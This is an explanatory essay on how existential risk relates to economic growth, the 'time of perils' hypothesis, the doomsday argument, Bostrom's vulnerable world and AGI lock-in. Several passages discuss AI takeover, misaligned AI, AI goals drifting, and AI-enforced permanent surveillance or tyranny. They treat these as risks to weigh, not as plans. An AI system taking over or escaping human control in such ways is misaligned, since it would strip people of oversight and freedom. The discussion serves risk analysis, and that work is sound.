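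Policy can change these results because, in the model, faster progress also leads the planner to take more precautions. With the simulation's values of β and γ, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun would reduce risk as long as ζ was below 5. That threshold is probably too generous, because it depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. They say their analysis isn't a thorough study of transition risk.

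The economist Charles Jones reaches a different conclusion about stopping because he assumes that a halted society is safe. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk, and there is no risk between advances. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without safety policy, his assumptions are equivalent to ζ = 1. Total risk then depends on the stopping point but not on the speed of progress.

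Suppose each doubling of technology carries about a 7% risk of catastrophe. If γ = 2, it is best to stop technological progress when consumption reaches 11 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If γ = 1.5, extra consumption keeps more of its value, and it is best to continue until consumption reaches 36 times that level. The discount rate doesn't affect the answer, because the benefits of being richer and the losses from extinction both last indefinitely.

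Jones, however, thinks accepting more risk could be worthwhile if AI helped people live longer, according to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! that compares Jones's work with *Existential Risk and Growth*. Someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption but may still value extra years of life highly.

Jones's case for a complete stop also depends on ζ being exactly 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if ζ is higher, progress can be made as safe as people like by going slowly enough, so slow progress is better than none. If ζ is lower, extremely fast progress carries almost no risk. Jones's result therefore doesn't follow from transition risk in general, though neither extremely slow nor extremely fast progress is a practical recommendation.

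The real world has both kinds of risk. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". To see why, suppose that making the next century's worth of progress at today's speed would add 0.1 to cumulative risk from living with existing technology. The table shows the chance of catastrophe during the same amount of progress at different speeds, with ζ = 2 and two levels of transition risk.

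| Speed relative to today's | If transition risk adds 0.025 at today's speed | If transition risk adds 0.4 at today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 63% | 65% |
| Half | 19% | 33% |
| The same | 12% | 39% |
| Double | 10% | 57% |
| Four times | 12% | 80% |

The safest speed of technological progress is double today's if transition risk is small and half of today's if it is large. In both cases, halting progress forever is the worst choice.

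Someone who thinks new technologies are much more dangerous than existing ones can accept the paper's mathematics and still favour slower progress, because a positive growth rate can be lower than the present one. 2PM, a business publication, therefore goes too far in treating the paper as a general argument against slowing down.

### Does safety keep pace with technology?

The argument for speed also depends on the assumption that safety measures advance faster when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the counterexample mentioned earlier, in which the hazard rate is A × x and safety measures reduce x in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². Here x depends on the date and not on the level of technology, A, so faster growth in A only adds to the risk.

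A halt is the safest choice in this example. If A stays at 1, the cumulative risk is 1, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance falls to about 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero.

Some real-world safeguards may depend more on time than on technology. Treaties take years to negotiate, and governments may need decades of experience to learn how to manage a dangerous technology. Faster computers or richer consumers wouldn't necessarily speed this up. Other safeguards, such as vaccines and disease detection, clearly do depend on technology. The effect of speeding up technological progress in general depends on which kind matters more, and we can't determine that from the models.

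Governments compete with each other, and a country that gives up growth for safety bears the whole loss while sharing the benefit with the rest of the world. The Kuznets curve leaves out this problem because it assumes a planner who always responds in the best way. Growing richer may not solve it, since a rich country can still fear falling behind its rivals.

Some evidence suggests that governments are already neglecting cheap ways to reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over ten years, less than 0.1% of the world's consumption, could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020, although that excludes the cost of regulation and spending on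 smaller disasters that also helps prevent larger ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their conclusion, but they argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of bringing later safety efforts forward. Even a failure that is short by historical standards may be enough. If most of the danger comes in the next few decades, a fifty-year delay in a government's response could be too long.

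### Is consumption the right thing to restrain?

David Thorstad, who is sceptical of claims that existential risk will fall, considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but still rejects it. *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*, explains that the 2020 model linked existential risk to consumption, while he thinks the worst risks probably come from the growth of technology. Rich people might willingly buy fewer goods in return for safety, but this would help little if the danger came from a small laboratory that could make a pathogen.

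*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post in a series on the 2020 paper, offers a partial defence. Ideas in a research paper do no damage until somebody uses them, so a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built any. The post calls this judgement speculative and also questions whether nuclear weapons are really like consumer goods. The defence is stronger for nuclear weapons, which need large, expensive facilities, than for anything a small group could make cheaply from published knowledge.

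Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, through the factor A^α, so the model no longer treats consumption as the only source of danger. But people still reduce risk by giving up consumption. Replacing x with C/A in the hazard rate gives

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

Because β is greater than α, better technology always makes society safer if consumption stays the same. Thorstad could reasonably doubt this for engineered pathogens or AI. The reply answers his objection to the old formula but does not establish whether sacrifices keep becoming more effective as dangerous technologies improve. If α and β are equal, lasting survival is impossible under the planner's best policy, even with exponential growth.

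The 2020 model depended on a similar assumption. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the model's conclusions came mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough, but hadn't checked this.

### Speeding up some technologies and delaying others

An alternative to halting all technological progress is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom called this policy "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. Under it, the order in which inventions arrive matters more than the overall pace.

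In the two-stage example above, suppose researchers develop defences early enough to halve the risk of the second stage. The chance of lasting survival rises from 55% to 70%, almost as much as if all progress were twice as fast, without making the next hundred years more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a targeted policy could well work better than speeding up or slowing down all research. For example, they suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may do more to reduce pandemic risk. Their results apply only to moving faster along a given technological path. Subsidising a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented changes the path and could increase the total risk.

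Another comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* proposes spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth constant, and says this is mostly what people worried about existential risk already do. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion on safety would cut a decade's risk by about 5%. If similar spending cut the hazard rate by the same proportion at every date in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it would help about twice as much as jumping ten years ahead.

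*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies a similar idea within AI research. In its model, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path after that delay. In one scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%. The figures come from a forecasting group's judgements, because nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides too little protection, the company can't meet both its safety target and its deadline.

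Choosing which technologies to delay is difficult, because the same research can have good and bad uses. Scientists who study how pathogens spread may help to design both vaccines and weapons. Delaying a technology can also lead people to use a worse one. *Safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. The campaigners weren't in favour of coal, but demand for energy kept growing, so less nuclear power meant burning more coal.

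## Is the present danger temporary?

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is unusually high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If it is true, humanity could last for an extremely long time once it gets through a few dangerous centuries. If it is false and human-made risk stays near Ord's estimate, humanity is unlikely to last a thousand years.

The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In his 1990s book *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what people may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard traces the idea to both Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote about the "hinge of history", a time with unusual influence over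 everything that follows. A time could be influential without being dangerous if, for instance, people were choosing institutions that would last for millennia. Ord calls the dangerous period the Precipice and expects it to last no more than a few centuries.

Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that the dangerous period must be short as well as temporary, and that the risk afterwards must be very low. The table uses his example of a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

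| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of outlasting it | Chance of also surviving the next million years if the later risk is 0.1% per century | If it is 0.01% per century | If it is 1 in a million per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 0.003% | 24% | 63% |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.0005% | 4% | 11% |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | Practically zero | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% would be an enormous achievement, but humanity would still have almost no chance of surviving a million years. To survive forever, it would also need the risk to keep falling after the time of perils ended.

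### The alternatives

Three other hypotheses make different claims about how risk changes over time.

| Hypothesis | Risk before modern technology | Risk now | Later risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk was never high | Low | Low | Low | Most estimates of human-made risk would have to be far too high |
| Risk was always high | High | High | High | Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries |
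| Risk has stepped up for good | Low | High | High | Why would people never learn to control the new dangers? |
| Time of perils | Low | High | Low | Why would they learn soon? |

We can reject the second hypothesis, because at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁸. The first is harder to reject, because the evidence for high risk today consists mostly of judgements about new technologies. But for the risk never to have been high, today's risk would have to be much lower than the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100, which is already far above the natural risk.

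The main dispute is over whether existential risk has risen permanently or will fall after a "time of perils". Thorstad argues that the usual reason for thinking risk is high today supports the first view. People worry because new technologies are so destructive, but future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

Comparisons with other dangers don't show whether the present one is temporary. If large changes in risk are rare, we should expect the present level to last. But many sudden dangers to a person's life, such as an infection or a gunshot, either kill quickly or pass. A long-lasting high risk of death is unusual, though partly because people who face one don't live long. Existential risk now comes mainly from technology, so the answer depends on how technology develops and what institutions do. Claims that risk will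 return to a low level or stay high for ever both need an argument.

### Will humanity become wiser?

Sagan thought the underlying problem was that technology was advancing faster than wisdom, so the danger would pass if people became wise enough to handle their new powers. Bostrom suggested that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices weaken and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks a group can develop virtues that its individual members lack.

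In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that these accounts leave out the important details. They don't explain what wisdom is, why it should increase quickly, or how it would make risk many times lower. He tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues:

- **Unity.** A country with 5% of the world's people has reason to care about only 5% of the harm to people alive now. A united world would care about all of it, which is 20 times as much. Thorstad considers this far too small an increase to end the time of perils.
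- **Patience.** Some governments have appointed commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to represent future generations. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could persuade mostly impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

If unity reduced a 20% risk per century by a factor of 20, the remaining 1% would still leave only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. But unity might reduce risk by a larger factor than it increases concern about risk. A truly united world would have no rival states to arm against, so it might eliminate some dangers altogether. It would still have to deal with small groups that wanted to cause a catastrophe. Institutions such as the United Nations are also very far from such unity.

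Thorstad accepts that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough, but he objects that nobody has made the case in detail. In a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the published version he says only that it is not well supported.

### Could dangerous discoveries run out?

Risk could also fall if the number of dangerous technologies is limited, as Ord conjectures it may be. If each one carries a one-time transition risk, and people eventually invent the last of them, the total transition risk is finite, but it could still be large. Ten inventions with a 5% risk each would leave a 60% chance of survival, while a hundred would leave 0.6%.

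Even if there were no new dangers left to discover, old ones would remain, such as the knowledge of how to make a deadly pathogen. Lasting safety would therefore also require permanent defences against every danger already discovered. The next section discusses Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, which concerns the possibility that there is no defence against one of them.

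Nobody knows how many dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. Rethink Priorities notes that technological progress may have no upper limit, in which case new threats could always appear. Even if there is a limit, some still unimagined technologies could be dangerous. A civilisation that discovers no new dangers for several centuries could still have some left to find.

### Shulman's reasons

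*the discount rate is not zero*, the EA Forum essay mentioned earlier, accepts that humanity might become resilient enough to eliminate natural risks, but calls a fall in the overall rate to zero unrealistic. In a September 2022 comment on it, Shulman replied that the rate would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a short encyclopedia entry, reproduces his seven reasons:

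- Wealth and technology could protect people from every natural disaster.
- Cheap ways to detect, block and destroy pathogens could make biological attacks ineffective.
- Advanced technology could let countries that stay out of a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production could shorten supply chains, so that economies could recover more easily from disruption.
- Settling space could prevent a local disaster from ending civilisation.
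- Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals fit human ones, could block misaligned AI and many other threats.
- Advanced technology could keep policies stable, for example through AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

The first and third reasons deal with only a small part of the danger in Ord's estimates. Removing natural disasters, natural pandemics and nuclear war together would lower his total of nearly 17% by about 0.1 percentage points. The fourth reason could help people recover from many kinds of disaster, but not from an AI takeover. Thorstad has similar doubts about settling space, which would help most against natural dangers.

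Thorstad also argues that technologies meant to provide safety can create new risks. Full protection from asteroids would require technology to deflect them, which could also be used to direct an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord is among those who oppose developing it for this reason. Shulman's second reason is more persuasive, because cheap detection and sterilisation of pathogens seem less open to misuse. They would also address a much larger risk, since Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. But defenders would have to stay ahead of every later advance in designing pathogens.

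Shulman's last reason includes a more general argument. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable condition. Suppose that in each century humanity has a chance s of entering a permanently safe condition and a chance r of an existential catastrophe. If neither happens, the next century offers the same chances. Humanity's chance of reaching safety first is then

s/(s + r)

If r is 1 in 6, s must also be at least 1 in 6 to give humanity an even chance of reaching safety. If s is only 1% per century, the chance is about 6%. The chance depends on the ratio of s to r, so slow progress towards safety is enough if the risk is low in the meantime. However, r must include permanent dystopias. A global police system that worked for billions of years would be stable whether it protected people or oppressed them, so stability alone isn't a reason to expect safety.

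In the same comment, Shulman argued that the essay's case against a very long future requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable condition. For example, if humanity would survive for a billion years once it was safe, a 50% chance of reaching safety would add 500 million years to its expected future, and even a 1% chance would add 10 million.

The expected length of humanity's future can be large even when long survival is unlikely. If humanity had a 1% chance of reaching safety and surviving for a billion years, it would still have a 99% chance of missing that future. In another online discussion, Thorstad stressed that assigning a probability to a future isn't an argument for it. Shulman gives reasons for his optimism, but most are brief predictions about technologies that don't yet exist.

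### Could AI end the time of perils?

Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets this argument aside, saying that it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in one paper. Two of Shulman's seven reasons rely directly on AI, so Thorstad's objections leave an important part of the case that the danger is temporary unanswered.

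Rethink Priorities examines what would have to be true for aligned AI to lower risk and keep it low. Five of the 18 premises mentioned earlier concern this step.

The AI must first be able to deal with every other existential risk. It might predict a supervolcanic eruption without being able to stop it, and war between great powers could be even harder to prevent. If attackers with engineered pathogens have a lasting advantage over defenders, AI would have to stop people from using those weapons, which could require more surveillance than the public would accept. Making an AI safer might also mean limiting its abilities, which would leave it less able to handle the other dangers.

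It must also prevent anyone from deploying a misaligned AI later. A dominant aligned system might manage this, but people might have to give up some freedom. The system must stay aligned through every later version, resisting attempts to corrupt it and gradual changes in its goals. If an AI guardian eliminated every other danger but had a 0.1% chance per century of becoming an existential threat itself, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries.

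Aligning an AI with its developers wouldn't be enough if the developers had bad aims. An AI that obeys its owners could help a terrorist group carry out an attack or a government take permanent control. The last premise is that no unknown danger destroys humanity before people or their AI systems recognise it and find a defence.

Bernard calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. But he warns against taking these numbers seriously, because the premises may not all be necessary and many are related. If the five discussed here were independent and had a 75% chance each, the chance that all were true would be 24%. The combined chance could be higher, because an AI capable of solving the other risks would probably also be better at stopping misaligned AI. Some of the premises may also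 be stronger than necessary. An AI that greatly reduced risk for a thousand years might give people time to find other safeguards, even if it didn't stay aligned for ever.

AI could instead make the dangerous period longer or worse. Rethink Priorities gives examples such as faster arms races and rapid progress in other dangerous technologies, including bioengineering. Even an aligned AI could increase risk if its users asked it for powerful inventions faster than they learned to control them. AI might also make people richer without making them much safer.

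Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates research, governments may have to make major decisions much faster than existing institutions can, with little time for long debate or trial and error. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, faster progress would make humanity safer only if protection kept up with it.

### The doomsday argument

All these arguments concern particular technologies and institutions. The doomsday argument is an attempt to predict humanity's future without such details, using the number of people who have already lived.

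Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. About 100 billion have been born so far. If you think of yourself as a random person from all of human history, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 in the first case and 1 in 2,000 in the second. Your position is therefore a thousand times more likely if humanity's future is short. Someone who initially gave the short future a 1% chance should raise that to about 91%.

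In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) argues that people should reason about their place in the order of human births as they would about an unknown blood type. People who don't know their blood type reasonably assume that they are more likely to have a common one than a rare one.

Simpson's formula for the chance that at least B more people will be born is

r/(r + B)

where r is the number born so far. If r is 100 billion, there is an even chance of at least another 100 billion births. At the recent rate of about 140 million births a year, this would take roughly 700 years. The formula gives a risk of about 0.14% in the first year. After allowing for uncertainty about the number of past births, Simpson puts the risk of extinction at about 0.2% per year this century, and the chance that humanity will not survive the century at 13%.

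If the birth rate stayed constant, the formula would give humanity about a 7% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 1 in 1,400 chance of lasting a million. The yearly risk would fall, but in the long run only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival. The argument therefore supports concern about the near future but counts against the second part of the time of perils hypothesis.

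The limit applies to births, not directly to years. If people lived much longer and had far fewer children, humanity could last a long time with few additional births. Simpson accepts this exception but notes that it no longer holds if we count moments of experience instead of people.

### Does your existence favour a longer future?

The most common reply to the doomsday argument is that your existence is also evidence. According to the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers. This makes hypotheses with more observers more likely, because they contain more people you could have been.

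In the example above, the long future has a thousand times as many people as the short one. Your existence therefore favours the long future by a factor of a thousand, and your early birth favours the short future by the same factor, so your original credences don't change. In general, if N people will ever live under a hypothesis, and N is at least the number born so far, the existence effect multiplies the hypothesis's probability by N and the birth-order effect divides it by N.

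Simpson rejects this reply. He argues that your existence may favour a universe with more observers overall, but those observers could belong to many small civilisations instead of a few large ones. Three imaginary universes show what his argument requires:

| Universe | Civilisations | People in each | Total people | People who are the 100-billionth in their civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 1,000 |
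| B | 1 | 200 trillion | 200 trillion | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 200 trillion | 200,000 trillion | 1,000 |

A and B have the same number of people, so the existence effect doesn't distinguish between them. But A has a thousand times as many people in our position, which favours short-lived civilisations. A and C have the same number of people in our position, so when we compare those two, the self-indication assumption favours neither and the doomsday argument fails.

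Simpson's conclusion therefore assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on how large each civilisation becomes, which implies that larger civilisations would be proportionally rarer. But it is hard to see why fewer civilisations would arise elsewhere if humanity survived another million years. If the number of civilisations doesn't depend on how long they last, the standard reply still works.

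But the self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. It can lead everyone to believe that they were born unusually early in their civilisation, which can't be true of most people. It can also overwhelmingly favour enormous populations before anyone has looked for evidence of them. In one of Simpson's examples, a starting assumption that allows up to 10¹⁰⁰ people leads to 99% confidence that the true number is more than 10⁹⁸.

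Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, so the 0.2% figure is much less well supported than the limit on natural risk drawn from humanity's survival record. The calculation also uses no information about pathogens, weapons or AI. A person born when only a billion people had lived could have used the same formula and given humanity a 1% chance of reaching 100 billion births. Simpson replies that a statistical method should sometimes fail for people in unusual positions. That is fair, but whether our position is unusual is part of the question.

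### What could the coming century show?

Surviving this century would do little to confirm the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in three possibilities: risk is close to zero throughout, it stays at 1 in 6 per century forever, or it stays at that level for two centuries and then falls almost to zero. The table shows how survival alone should change these credences.

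| Centuries survived | Risk was never high | Risk has stepped up for good | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 54% | 9% | 37% |

The chance of surviving the first two centuries is exactly the same whether the risk has risen permanently or only for a "time of perils". People who survived ten centuries would have good evidence against a permanent rise, but they would still have trouble telling whether they had escaped a great danger or had never faced one.

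Evidence about particular dangers could distinguish the hypotheses sooner. It would support the time of perils if cheap defences stopped new pathogens faster than people created them with better design tools, if countries reduced their nuclear arsenals and kept them small through later crises, or if successive generations of powerful AI stayed under control without ever greater effort. Repeated near misses, or new kinds of weapon that spread before anyone had a defence, would favour a permanent step up in risk. A long run of powerful inventions that caused little trouble even without special precautions would suggest that risk was never high.

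None of this could show that risk had fallen far enough. Success against known dangers might convince people that the risk was below 1% per century, but it could hardly show whether it was 0.1% or 1 in a million. Humanity would need a survival record of about 230 million years to rule out rates above 1 in a million per century from that record alone, by the weaker standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural risk.

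## Could a civilisation guard itself forever, and at what price?

If a discovery made it easy to destroy civilisation, and nobody could build a defence against it, people could survive only by stopping anyone from using it for as long as the knowledge existed. Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that this would require, among other things, the ability to watch everyone on Earth and an authority that can overrule any state. Either could itself lead to an existential catastrophe.

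### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

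His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they shouldn't publish. Once the method was known, governments couldn't have removed all the world's glass, metal and batteries, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

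The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
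- States have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a vulnerable world might still have a long future. Lasting safety depends on whether the world is vulnerable in a stricter sense, which Bostrom also defines, where the default result is an existential catastrophe.

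He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction (Type-1) | "Easy nukes" made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain a strong reason to attack (Type-2a) | "Safe first strike": a state that attacks first can destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons | Global governance |
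| Many people each gain by doing a little harm (Type-2b) | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| A technology has a hidden danger (Type-0) | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter | More caution and better risk assessment |

Policing and global governance offer little protection against a technology with a hidden danger. As Bostrom defines this case, even perfectly coordinated leaders would go ahead with the technology, because they would wrongly believe the benefits outweighed the risks. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release energy equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. A world government's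 scientists could make the same kind of mistake.

### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom first considers two other responses, stopping technological progress and changing people's motives. He thinks stopping all technological progress is hardly realistic, and would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. Changing motives would help when only a few states had the dangerous technology, but not much when anyone could use it. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5 to 10% of that range.

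The remaining options are very effective policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would require an institution that could force every state to give up a dangerous technology and to police its own citizens. Under the hypothesis, this institution could be a world body or a single dominant superpower.

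Bostrom claims that universal surveillance and world government together would protect against most vulnerabilities. He thinks nobody should be confident that the world isn't vulnerable, but he doesn't claim that it is. He also doesn't claim that either measure would be good overall. He says little in the paper about their disadvantages and offers one reason in their favour, which is stronger the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable.

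Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next. Governments could then have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build, so they might build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom accepts that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate the rest of the system.

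### How reliable must the guards be?

The required reliability depends on how much damage one attacker can do. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt in a lifetime and the police stopped 99.9% of attempts, eight would succeed.

If each successful attempt destroys a city, humanity loses about eight cities per generation, which would be horrific, but civilisation could survive it. If a single success releases a pathogen that kills everyone, humanity has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surviving the generation. To raise that chance to 90%, the police would have to miss no more than one attempt in 76,000. For a 90% chance of surviving a hundred generations, they would have to miss no more than one in 7.6 million.

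The guards must also keep working. A regime could be almost perfect for centuries and then lapse because of a civil war, an economic collapse or complacency. The table is based on the assumptions that a lapse happens once every 1,000 years on average, that nobody can use the weapon between lapses, and that during a lapse there is a 10% chance per year that someone uses it to cause an existential catastrophe.

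| Length of each lapse | Chance that a lapse is fatal | Survive 10,000 years | Survive a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| One year | 9.5% | 39% | Practically zero |
| Ten years | 63% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

If one lapse in ten is fatal, the regime can lapse no more than once every 144,000 years on average to have an even chance of lasting a million years. That interval is nearly 30 times as long as the roughly 5,000 years people have been able to write.

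A civilisation can stop guarding against a particular weapon if someone invents an affordable defence against it. If no defence is possible and the civilisation keeps the ability to make the weapon, it remains vulnerable and has to guard against the weapon forever.

### Could an institution last that long?

No government has come close to lasting that long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that past governments failed for reasons that might not apply once AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They discuss four sources of instability:

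- **Foreign powers.** Invaders destroyed both the Reich and the Aztec empire. A world government would have no foreign enemies, unless it met aliens.
- **Ageing and death.** The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems wouldn't have to age or die. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so this may matter less than Caplan thinks.
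- **New technologies and ideas.** The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism to spread. A government that was already dominant could survive such changes or prevent them.
- **Rebellion.** Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police turned against them or stood aside. A government that used loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on human supporters.

The government would also have to preserve an understanding of its original purpose. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess how its drafters would have judged new situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole AI minds that understand the original goals in detail and can answer questions about new cases.

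Keeping many copies of information protects it from damage. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the system always follows the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03%. With 11, it is less than one in two billion.

This works only if the copies fail independently. If the designers misunderstood the goal, every copy will share the mistake, and an experience that changes one copy's values may change the others' too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose restarting an unaltered early version for important decisions, since its values have not drifted. In the extreme, the institution could ban any philosophical inquiry that might change its values, or halt technological progress so that no difficult new cases arose.

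They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. They think it is more likely than not that a society could also remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are less sure that it could prevent AI values from drifting than that it could store information or resist attack. They are describing what would be possible if people had solved AI alignment, and they make no claim that anyone will build such an institution.

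Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a much fuller argument, but no experiment can test a claim about millions of years.

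An institution could guard humanity forever, rather than just for millions of years, only if its failure rate fell fast enough that the rate summed over all future time was finite. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could become more stable gradually, first planning to last for decades, then for centuries. If its failure rate halves each time its age doubles, the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is only just too slow, so the institution will eventually fail. If the rate falls to a third each time, the institution has some chance of lasting forever.

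### When the guard becomes the catastrophe

The features that would make a protective government last would also make a tyranny last. People have escaped from tyrannies because a foreign army invaded, a dictator died, soldiers changed sides or new ideas spread. A permanent protective government would remove most of these ways out. Caplan also argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a single world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own.

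Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that a dominant institution could use close surveillance of everyone to stop people building weapons of mass destruction, but also to stop them forming a rival institution or leaving to settle space. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Suppose the world has a probability v of being vulnerable, and that a vulnerable world always suffers an existential catastrophe if it is unguarded. A guard prevents a fraction e of these catastrophes but has a probability q of becoming a permanent tyranny. Under these assumptions, humanity's chance of a good future is 1 − v without the guard and (1 − q)(1 − v(1 − e)) with it, so the risk of tyranny is worth accepting if the second value is higher.

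| Chance that the world is vulnerable | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny if the guard always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

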